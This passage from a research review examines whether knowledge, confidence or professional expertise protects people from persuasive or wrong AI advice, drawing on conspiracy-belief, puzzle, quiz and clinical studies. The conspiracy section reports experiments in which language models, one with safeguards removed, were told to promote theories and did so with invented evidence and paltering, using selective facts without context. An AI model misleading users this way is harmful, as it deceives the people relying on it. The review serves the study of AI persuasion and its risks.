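| Had seriously considered being wrong | 10.7 | 16.2 | 2.7 (0.1 to 5.4) |
| Education | 15.6 | 10.4 | −2.6 (−5.3 to 0.1) |
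| Importance of the belief | 15.8 | 11.0 | −2.4 (−5.4 to 0.6) |
| Friends and family share the belief | 14.3 | 10.7 | −1.8 (−4.8 to 1.2) |
| Strength of initial belief | 14.1 | 12.3 | −0.9 (−3.8 to 2.0) |

Prior exposure made little difference to the estimates. The single message produced similar falls of 10.7 points at low exposure and 10.0 at high exposure. But given the interval for the full conversation, people with low exposure could have moved anywhere from about 4 points less to about 7 points more than people with high exposure. A 7-point difference would be more than half the average effect.

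Costello, Pennycook and Rand also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. It favoured no moderation by prior exposure over some moderation by about 11 to 1. This is weaker evidence than the ratio suggests, because the hypothesis of some moderation put a one in three chance on changes of more than 20 points per standard deviation, although the whole effect of the conversation was only 13 points. Almost any realistic result would have counted against it. If the hypothesis had been for changes of around 3 points, the same data would favour no moderation by only about 2 to 1.

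Education came closer to having a clear effect. Less educated people moved about 50% more than more educated people, though the interval for the difference only just includes zero. With the single message, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with people moving 1.2 points more per standard deviation of education (−1.7 to 4.2). If education protected people by helping them assess evidence, it should have done so in both formats.

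People who had found earlier counterarguments weak changed their beliefs by 7 points less than people who had not. They may have heard only poor arguments, or they may tend to dismiss any argument against what they believe. People who had seriously considered being wrong changed their beliefs more. Neither result was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but both suggest that how people responded to earlier arguments may matter more than how many they heard. A separate analysis of an earlier experiment by the same researchers also found larger effects among people who scored higher on open-minded thinking, although participants answered those questions about 12 days after the conversation.

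The effect did not differ significantly by age, religiosity or party. It did vary with trust in AI in a pooled sample of 2,594 people, by 2.1 points for each step on a seven-point scale. The largest difference was between women, whose belief fell by 17.3 points, and men, whose belief fell by 8.9. This was the only one of 12 comparisons in this experiment that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it did not appear in the researchers' other new experiment or in either of their two earlier ones. A single significant moderator, even after correction, is therefore weak evidence until another experiment replicates it.

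### Facts and what people already know

The other new experiment, which had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, helps to explain why prior knowledge ought to matter. Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which features made it effective. They told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. In other versions, they had the AI inform instead of persuade, or write about half as much. None of these changes detectably weakened the effect, although the comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

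The AI was much less persuasive when told not to use facts or reasoned arguments. Belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard conversation. Under this instruction, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and made an average of 0.7 specific, checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 13 under the other instructions.

If the AI persuades people mainly through facts, those who already know the facts should change their minds less. The measure of prior exposure can't test this, because it doesn't show which facts people know. Someone may have argued with relatives about the moon landing for years without hearing that a horizontal rod held out the flag, which was one of the AI's claims. That person would score higher on exposure than someone who had read about the rod in a single article and never discussed the subject, yet would have more to learn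 from the AI. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest measuring how familiar people are with the arguments the AI uses.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

Talking someone out of a false belief doesn't show whether knowledge protects against a misleading AI, because the AI has the better evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) therefore randomly assigned AI models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory. Their four experiments included 3,996 Americans who were unsure about the theory and had rated their belief in it between 25 and 75, so everyone could move at least 25 points in either direction.

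The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points (12.2 to 15.1) when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points (10.1 to 14.1) when the AI argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. Automated fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories as false, yet arguing against them was not consistently more persuasive on average. It did produce more of the very large changes. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it.

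Many of the claims supporting the theories were false, including 27 percent of those from the model without safeguards and 23 percent of those from standard GPT-4o. In the fourth experiment, which used newer models, the share was 41 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 82 percent for Grok 4 and 89 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Participants in the first experiment nevertheless rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against. They also rated the arguments for the theories higher on how much new information they contained, at 6.2 versus 5.1 on a 10-point scale.

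Prior knowledge offers limited protection against evidence the AI has invented, because that evidence is new to informed and uninformed people alike. An informed person has to notice that it conflicts with something they know or sounds implausible, which is harder than recognising a familiar point. Few people can look up a dozen claims in the middle of a conversation.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points (2.5 to 6.6), while its effect when arguing against them hardly changed. The drop was partly because in 15 percent of the conversations it did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64 percent of the effect of the version that could invent evidence.

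It did this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which the researchers call paltering. Even without the instruction, the most accurate quarter of conversations in favour of a theory raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments. Knowledge may protect people less against this kind of argument than against false claims, because a reader has to know what has been left out.

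Model developers can prevent much of this. When instructed to argue for the theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points as a result. A correction also worked well. After the first experiment, participants who had heard false claims learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted those claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than at the start. But the correction came immediately and addressed exactly what each person had heard. Users who never learn about a covert slant can't expect that kind of correction.

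### What a causal forest can find

To find out whose beliefs changed most, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues pooled the four experiments and used a causal forest, a machine-learning method built from many decision trees. Each tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they finished college or whether their trust in AI is above 4 out of 7. The questions are those that best separate people strongly affected by a treatment from those weakly affected.

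Each branch ends in a group of similar people, some of whom heard the case for a conspiracy theory and some the case against. The difference between the average belief changes of those two sets of people is the estimated effect for people like them. A single tree gives unstable estimates, so the method grows many trees on random parts of the data and combines them. It can detect patterns that a linear analysis would miss, such as a trait that matters only among older people.

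The effect here is a swing, the difference between how strongly someone would believe the theory if the AI argued for it and if the AI argued against it. It averaged 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter. Trust in AI was the strongest predictor, with a swing 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation increase in trust. Frequent use of AI went with a swing 4.2 points smaller. The swing also varied by theory, from 18.3 points for a cover-up at Area 51 to 38.7 for the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job. Party, conservatism, religiosity, race and age did not reliably predict the swing.

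The swing was 1.6 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of education (p = 0.042), with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 3.1 points smaller. Someone one standard deviation above the average education would therefore swing about 3 points less than someone one standard deviation below it, compared with a swing of 25.7 points in the first experiment. The evidence for even that small difference is weak, because the p-value is close to 0.05 and around ten traits were examined.

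Every participant heard arguments for one side or the other. The researchers left out a control group because people in earlier studies hardly changed their belief after a chat about an unrelated topic. Any drift not caused by the AI's arguments should affect both groups equally and cancel out when one group's change is subtracted from the other's to get the swing. But each group's change on its own is only a before-and-after difference, so it could include that drift.

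We need those two parts to tell whether education protects people. Suppose education makes people follow a false argument 5 points less and a true argument 5 points more. That is the discernment one hopes for from informed people, yet the swing would not change. A smaller swing could also mean that educated people are slightly more stubborn whatever they hear. The estimate of −1.6 is compatible with either discernment or stubbornness.

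The forest also included only conversations in which the model argued its assigned side. Models failed to do this far more often when assigned to promote a theory. If these failures occurred mainly with certain theories, the people who heard the case for a theory and those who heard the case against were no longer fully comparable.

### Phone calls and larger samples

*The Sound of Persuasion*, published in *PNAS* in 2026, used AI phone calls with 4,300 Americans to test whether a male voice persuades better than a female one. According to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век, the calls lasted two to three minutes, and GPT-4o asked for each person's view on defence spending or aid to the poor, then argued for the opposite. People moved toward the AI's position on average, and the sex of the voice made no significant difference. They moved further on defence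 than on aid. Women moved further than men, but this is an observed association with no established cause. Although the study was large, none of these comparisons involves knowledge, so they don't show whether less informed people change their minds more.

The 2025 experiments on elections and policy in *Nature* and *Science* are better known, mainly for their average effects. The *Nature* study had just over 2,300 participants in the United States, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A sample that size would detect a 4-point gap between informed and uninformed people only about half the time, under the same assumptions as the earlier calculations for 2,000 people. The *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were many times larger and recorded political knowledge, so their data could reveal a much smaller gap.

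Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues came closest to answering this directly, with a contest between AI and human persuaders. The AI's advantage over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue, but that doesn't show how much either persuader changed informed people's minds.

### Interest, education and exposure as stand-ins for knowledge

Even imperfect measures are enough to show that AI persuades more than just people who know little. Believers with above-average exposure to counterarguments still lowered their belief by 12.4 points (interval 8.6 to 16.3), and people with above-average interest in politics still moved toward the side that the AI argued. The experiments do not settle whether they moved less than others, and a null result for a stand-in for knowledge is even less informative than one for knowledge itself.

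Suppose persuasion falls by 3 points for each additional standard deviation of knowledge, and that political interest has a correlation of 0.4 with knowledge but no effect of its own. Persuasion would then fall by only 1.2 points for each additional standard deviation of interest. A test as precise as the one for prior exposure in *Just the Facts* would detect the 3-point slope 57 percent of the time and the 1.2-point slope 14 percent of the time. A researcher who measured interest would probably report no moderation, even though knowledge mattered a good deal.

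The stand-ins for knowledge probably also have effects of their own, which makes them even harder to interpret. Interested people may hold firmer opinions, which should make them change their minds less, but they may also read the AI's answers more closely, which could make them change their minds more. Breadth of news use reflects how widely people look for news, not how much they remember. Education comes closer to general knowledge, but a chemist with a doctorate may know nothing about gun laws. Education also gives people practice in arguing, which can help them defend mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones.

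Most of these analyses also test whether belief change rises or falls steadily with knowledge, so they could miss a pattern in which moderately informed people change their minds most. Only the causal forest could have detected such a pattern, but it didn't include a measure of knowledge.

The choice of participants also narrows the range of knowledge, because the people best protected by what they knew were the least likely to take part. Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied only people who believed a conspiracy theory, which excluded anyone already convinced by the counterarguments. Participants who reported high exposure had heard the case against their belief but still held it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues studied only people who were unsure, which excluded most of those who know enough about a theory to reject it.

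## Do people give way because they lack knowledge or because they lack confidence?

Opinions on gun control can't be marked right or wrong, so when someone in a political experiment holds firm against an AI, researchers can't tell whether that person knew better or was just confident. Questions with right answers let researchers separate the two by recording people's answers and their confidence before the AI argues with them. Jones and colleagues did this in four experiments, using the 30 puzzles on which their students had scored no better than guessing. One is about which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. It moves forward, because the heavier air surges to the back.

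### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered the puzzles and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Jones and colleagues treat 0 as a pure guess, so 50 is halfway between guessing and certainty. Each participant then discussed five of the puzzles with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend and allowed the AI models to lie. They told participants that the study involved some deception and that the adviser might not always be correct, but not that the adviser had been assigned an answer.

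The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser defended the right answer every time, an unhelpful one defended the wrong answer every time, and a mixed one did each half the time. Some participants received feedback, meaning they learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows the share of participants who switched to its answer.

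| Experiment | Puzzle in the fifth conversation | Feedback | Helpful adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | One the student was sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | One the student was sure about and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

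Without feedback, the AI led students to change 89 percent of the answers they were unsure about and 44 percent of those they were sure about. Each extra 10 points of initial confidence predicted 11 percent lower odds of switching in the first experiment and 21 to 24 percent lower odds in the other three.

The contrast between 89 and 44 percent depends partly on how giving way is defined. Students in the second experiment averaged only 23 points of confidence in their answer to the last puzzle, so a small push could take them across the midpoint. Those in the third averaged 95 and had to cross almost half the scale to reach it. By the researchers' formula, about 40 percent of the unsure students and 3 percent of the sure ones would switch by chance, which leaves 49 and 41 percentage points attributable to the AI.

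Both groups also moved a similar distance. On a scale where 100 points separate certainty in one answer from certainty in the other, unsure students moved about 45 points toward the AI's answer and sure students moved about 39. But the unsure students started closer to the AI's answer, so they covered roughly 73 percent of the distance left to them, compared with 40 percent for the sure students. Confidence clearly made people less likely to end up agreeing with the AI, but how much it reduced the effect of what the AI told them is less clear.

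The mix of puzzles also differed between the experiments. In the second, 31 of the 127 final puzzles asked whether both coasts of Ireland are visible from a plane at 30,000 feet, compared with only one of 420 in the third. For some puzzles, the wrong answer was hard to defend. One asked when a jar of sourdough starter that doubles daily and fills up on day 10 would be half full, and GPT-4.5 abandoned the wrong answer in 54 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to defend it. This was a common final puzzle in the third experiment, so some of the resistance attributed to confident students came from the model failing to keep arguing.

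### What the expertise ratings can show

At the end of the session, participants rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. People who rated themselves higher had given more accurate answers at the start and been more confident in them. But they were no better at resisting the adviser, in any one subject or across all three. In probability, they were slightly more likely to give way. Jones and colleagues suggest that a willingness to think carefully about the argument may help people resist more than expertise does.

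This is weak evidence that knowledge gives no protection, because few participants had much expertise. Only 3 percent rated themselves "advanced", while 19 percent chose "none". Three of the four experiments used psychology undergraduates with an average age of about 21. Comparing students who know no physics with students who remember some from school can't show how a physicist would respond. Experiments with clinicians and lawyers are a better test of how experts respond.

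The ratings also barely measured knowledge of these puzzles. Each unit of self-rated expertise went with a 0.07 increase in the log-odds of a correct answer, enough to raise a score from 50 percent to about 52. If self-rated experts hardly knew more than anyone else, they had little extra knowledge to resist with. Participants rated themselves after the conversations, when some had just learned that several of their most confident answers were wrong.

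The choice of puzzles then removed much of any advantage the experts had. For the first four conversations, the researchers picked four puzzles that each person had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. Someone who got 25 of the 30 right still had to discuss two of their five mistakes. On those puzzles, a sensible expert should give way to an adviser who is right. If experts resist bad advice and accept good advice, the two effects can cancel out in a test of overall resistance, which is the only kind of test that Jones and colleagues report for expertise.

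### Willingness to think

Need for cognition was a better predictor. In the first three experiments, people one standard deviation higher on this trait were 3.9 percentage points less likely to adopt the AI's answer. Of the ten traits on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion, it was the only one that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and only for the change in confidence. It narrowly missed significance for switching.

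Shaw and Nave (2026) found the same pattern in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments where 1,372 people could consult an AI on an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Participants with lower fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or a lower need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking hard) were more likely to adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that accuracy fell to about 31 percent when the AI was wrong, and that people who enjoy thinking hard rejected the wrong answers more often.

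Both sets of experiments used puzzles that people can work out for themselves, which makes effort unusually useful. A person who thinks long enough about the sourdough jar will see that it is half full the day before it is full, but the transport planner's neighbour can't work out just by thinking what happened to traffic in cities that introduced road charges. On subjects like that, need for cognition might protect people much less, and knowledge might protect them more.

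### Confident and right

Jones and colleagues pooled 677 experimental conversations in which an AI disagreed with the participant and its track record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. The AI succeeded in 81 percent of conversations when it argued for the right answer and 71 percent when it argued for the wrong one. In the estimated success rates, this advantage for right answers depended heavily on the participant's initial confidence.

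| Participant's first answer | 50 percent confident | 90 percent confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right, so the AI argued for the wrong answer | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong, so the AI argued for the right answer | 83% | 77% |

At 50 percent confidence the truth advantage was about 1 percentage point, and at 90 percent it was 17 points. Nearly all of the increase came from people who were right and did not give way. People who were confidently wrong gave way almost as readily as people who were unsure.

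Confidence can't be the only thing that made people resist, because equally confident people differed by 17 points depending on whether they were right. Perhaps those who were right had reasons for their answers and could use them against a false argument, but then they should also have been better at ignoring a bare hint, and they weren't. In the third experiment, some students received a one-line message stating "the correct answer" instead of a conversation. In the first four rounds without feedback, false hints changed 32 percent of the answers they contradicted and true hints changed 25 percent. In conversations, false advice changed 48 percent and true advice 81 percent.

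So the students who were right may not have known much more at the outset. They may have noticed faults once the AI had to explain a wrong answer, or remembered something relevant only when the argument touched on it. Either way, they needed enough confidence to keep questioning a fluent adviser, and there had to be a fault in the argument that they could find. Jones and colleagues did this pooled analysis after seeing the separate results. In their planned tests, they found no truth advantage among unsure students in the first two experiments.

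At 50 percent confidence, people adopted the AI's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. People this unsure gain a good deal from an accurate AI and lose about as much from an inaccurate one, and they can't tell which they are using from how readily they agree with it. People are also most likely to ask an AI for help when they are this unsure.

Confident people are safer only if their confidence is justified. Participants gave 21 percent of their initial answers with at least 90 percent confidence, and 45 percent of those were wrong. Fewer than one answer in eight was therefore both confident and right. The puzzles were deliberately misleading, so that share should be higher for ordinary questions, but the figures show why telling people to trust themselves would protect them poorly.

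### Finding out that the adviser is unreliable

People who can't judge an argument might still learn to distrust an adviser that is often wrong. Jones and colleagues' participants did when they received feedback. In the first experiment, students gave way to the unhelpful AI in 56 percent of their disagreements with it in the first round and 35 percent in the fourth. But when the fifth puzzle was one that students were unsure about, 61 percent followed the AI despite its four wrong answers in a row. Those students rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, and thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

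When participants got no feedback, an AI that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. This is surprising, because participants did notice some of the falsehoods. Across the first two experiments, they gave way in 84 percent of disagreements in the opening conversation when the AI was right and in 57 percent when it was wrong. Those who rejected a false claim apparently didn't conclude that the AI was unreliable. People rarely get prompt, indisputable feedback on political questions, so they may talk to a slanted model for months without the feedback that made these students more cautious.

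The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using 263 decision-makers recruited online, all of whom received feedback. People gave way to GPT-5 in 83 percent of conversations and to human advisers in 65 percent. A good record also increased the AI's influence more than it increased the human advisers'. In the final round, people followed a helpful AI 90 percent of the time and a mixed one 55 percent of the time, while the figures for human advisers were 51 and 45 percent. Many human advisers did not understand the answers they were defending, so their explanations may have offset the benefit of having been right.

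Human advisers were also poor at defending false answers. In the final round, they succeeded 65 percent of the time with a true answer and 33 percent with a false one, compared with 78 and 63 percent for GPT-5. The gap between true and false answers was significant for humans and just short of significance for GPT-5, but the two gaps did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that people resist a falsehood more easily from a person than from an AI.

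### Quizzes with money at stake

The students in the first three experiments earned nothing for being right, and people might defend their answers better if mistakes cost them money. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for persuading them. In the main study, 180 people took a ten-question quiz alone, 354 took it while chatting with a human persuader, and another 354 while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions covered trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. For each question, persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. A second study used DeepSeek v3 and a separate group of solo quiz takers.

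| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Change when the persuader argued for the right answer | Change when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | +12.2 points | −15.1 points |
| Human | 70.2% | +7.8 points | −7.8 points |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | +8.3 points | −17.5 points |

Incorrect advice lowered accuracy more than correct advice raised it because there was more accuracy to lose. Without help, people would have answered 29.8 percent of the main quiz wrongly. Claude's correct advice eliminated 41 percent of those errors, while its incorrect advice spoiled 22 percent of the answers that would have been right. For DeepSeek the figures were 34 and 23 percent. Correct advice therefore had the larger proportional effect on these questions, which people knew something about. That advantage was weaker and less consistent on Jones and colleagues' puzzles,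 where participants started near 50 percent accuracy. The comparison fits the idea that people need some knowledge before correct advice sways them more than incorrect advice, though the two quizzes differed in many other ways, and Liu and colleagues did not compare informed with uninformed participants.

The AI models became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points ahead of human persuaders, measured by how often people chose the answer it defended, and lost about one point per question. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 per question. The decline was mostly in arguments for wrong answers, where Claude lost 1.6 points per question. Human persuaders showed no decline.

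People who stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it became more sceptical, following 60.5 percent of its advice afterwards compared with 72.6 percent before. People who hold out that firmly are probably harder to persuade anyway, which could explain part of the drop. But the same should be true of people who held out against a human persuader, and the share of advice they followed hardly changed, from 60.0 to 59.1 percent.

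This seems to contradict the finding that people don't learn to distrust an adviser without feedback. But the experiments by Jones and colleagues may have been too small to detect a drop of this size. Their comparison between helpful and unhelpful advisers has a margin of error of about 13 points in the second experiment and about 20 in the third. Liu and colleagues' participants also had money at stake and twice as many rounds in which to become suspicious. Their result offers some hope that people can learn from experience, but mainly those who are sure enough of an answer to recognise bad advice. Someone who knows little about any of the questions would rarely recognise it.

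### Firm beliefs, detailed answers and tone

Most everyday AI answers are shorter and less insistent than these conversations. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 Americans single written answers about factual claims and opinions. Before and after reading each answer, participants set a slider between 0 and 100, but could not choose 50. The answers were written at two levels of detail and in three tones: hedged (e.g. "I'm not sure"), neutral, and emphatic (e.g. "undoubtedly").

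People changed sides less often and moved less toward the AI's position when their initial beliefs were stronger. This agrees with Jones and colleagues, but some of it follows from the scale, because people near either end have further to go to change sides and less room to move if the AI agrees with them. The researchers measured how firmly people held each belief, not what they knew about it, so they can't tell whether the firm beliefs were informed.

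Detailed answers with more facts, statistics and citations more than doubled the odds that someone would change sides. A neutral tone also more than doubled those odds compared with a hedged one. An emphatic tone did not significantly raise them. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.6 points with the neutral tone, 13.2 with the emphatic tone and 10.6 with the hedged tone. Liu and colleagues had linked part of Claude's persuasive advantage over humans to words such as "absolutely" and "completely", but this was only a correlation. Wu and colleagues varied the tone at random and found that an emphatic tone was no more persuasive than a neutral one.

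Differences in detail and tone appeared larger among people with weak initial beliefs, although the researchers did not formally test this. People with weak beliefs were also more likely to misread which side the AI was on, which happened in about 10 percent of all cases. So even when the answer is short and on the screen, some people may not receive the message in Zaller's sense.

In the factual task the AI was always right, and the share of correct judgements rose from 63 to 80 percent, so being open to persuasion helped people. The study doesn't show whether a wrong answer with the same detail and tone would have persuaded them as much.

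### Confidence that comes from the AI

AI advice can also create confidence that people didn't bring to the conversation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was usually a mistake.

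In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In the third experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues asked people how confident they were after each question. Access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent. Paying people 10 cents for a correct answer and charging them 10 cents for a wrong one made them consult the AI a little less, but confidence was still 74 with AI, compared with 38 without it. In a later experiment, when the advice appeared automatically and no money was at stake, people declined to answer only 1 percent of the time.

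In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students' average confidence on the final puzzle also rose from 21 to 76 after they talked to the AI, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 percent. A confidence rating taken after an AI has answered is therefore partly a result of persuasion, so researchers can't use it to explain who resisted.

When these people return to the subject, they will feel sure of an answer they had recently been guessing at, and would count as confident by these experiments' measures. The estimates suggest that a good argument could still correct most of them, since 77 percent of participants who were 90 percent confident in a wrong answer gave way to the right one. But those participants had formed their mistaken beliefs without the AI's help. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether a belief is as easy to correct when an AI has supplied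 it along with reasons for it.

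## Does professional expertise protect people from wrong AI answers?

Hardly anyone in the puzzle experiments was an expert, and studies of professionals compare people whose knowledge differs more. In the few of these studies that gave the same wrong AI advice to more and less experienced people, the more experienced followed it less often but still followed much of it.

Researchers call this automation bias, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. It can occur without a persuasive argument, and many medical AI systems display only a category or a yes or no. This effect may also occur when people believe the advice comes from a human. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the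 researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

People can also rely on a system when it flags nothing. In another study in the review, ten British breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them.

### The same advice for beginners and professionals

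*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest comparison of professionals with different levels of experience. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

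When the AI's suggestion was correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all gave the right rating 80 to 82 percent of the time. When it was wrong, they gave the right rating 20, 25 and 46 percent of the time, respectively. Testing radiologists only on cases the AI got right would therefore show almost no difference by experience.

These figures don't show how many of the radiologists' errors the AI's suggestions caused. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI. The 12 mammograms the AI got wrong may have been harder to read, and the most experienced radiologists might have read them better even without AI. Sánchez also notes that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. Frequent errors may have made the experienced radiologists more cautious,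 so a rare error in a real hospital could mislead more of them.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands, and recorded their opinions before showing them the AI's answer. The participants then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, an image classifier, followed by its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The researchers deliberately used a system that performed poorly on clinical images, and it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

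After a wrong AI diagnosis, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among qualified radiographers. Students also reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis 32.7 percent of the time, compared with 19.3 percent for radiographers, a statistically significant difference. The falls in accuracy are much less certain because they are based on 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, and chance could easily account for a gap of 5 points.

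The third comparison used a language model. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort instead of talent. GPT-4 labelled each example as effective or not, sometimes with an explanation, and the researchers made sure that 4 of every 20 labels were wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in all three studies. For the tutoring study, the figures with AI are averages across the four versions of the display, and the figures for correct advice are calculated from the published averages.

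| Participants | AI right | AI wrong | Same kind of cases as "AI wrong", without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% | not tested |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81% | 25% | not tested |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% | not tested |
| Student radiographers | 57% | 49% | 59% |
| Qualified radiographers | 65% | 64% | 69% |
| People without tutor training | 89% | 20% | 46% |
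| Trained tutors | 82% | 30% | 48% |

In each study, the less experienced people did worse when the AI was wrong. But the tutors' resistance probably didn't come from greater knowledge. Without AI, the tutors judged 70 percent of all the examples correctly, compared with 71 percent for the people without training. Everyone had read guidelines on effective praise beforehand, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. Perhaps their training made them more confident. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. Professional experience usually brings both knowledge and confidence, so comparing professionals with beginners can't separate the two as well as the puzzle experiments could.

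### Physicians and language models

Language models give physicians advice more like a colleague's opinion, with reasons and sometimes references. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how physicians respond when that advice is wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to receive either unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o or recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six written cases. Physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

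Blinded assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9 percent with unaltered recommendations and 73.3 percent with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95 percent interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is an average over all six cases, only three of which had errors in the flawed version. If the errors did not affect scores on the three sound cases, they lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5 percent of the time with unaltered recommendations and 76.1 percent with flawed ones.

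Medical training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong AI answers. The trial can't show whether it helped at all, because there was no group without medical training, and the published summary does not compare junior with senior physicians. All participants had also completed a 20-hour course on AI, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined errors the system made on its own, rather than errors planted by researchers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, 20 of them with at least ten years' experience after residency, each answered 16 questions. They then saw a language model's answer with extracts from textbooks and guidelines, rated whether each extract supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from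 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Physicians switched to the model's answer 64.3 percent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6 percent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still gave up about a third of the correct answers that the model contradicted.

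Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no extract supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. An extract can discuss the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct, and a busy reader may miss this. The numbers are small, however, and the physicians rated the extracts after seeing the model's answer, so some may have found the extracts unconvincing because they already doubted the answer.

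Chanda and colleagues report that physicians improved at every level of experience, but they don't break down responses to wrong answers by experience. Neither does *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which had four groups of seven physicians, from recent residency graduates to consultant haematologists. Each physician diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, then saw ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1. The non-specialists started well behind the specialists, but improved so much after seeing the list that the groups no longer differed significantly. Groups of seven are too small to show that the physicians had become equally good.

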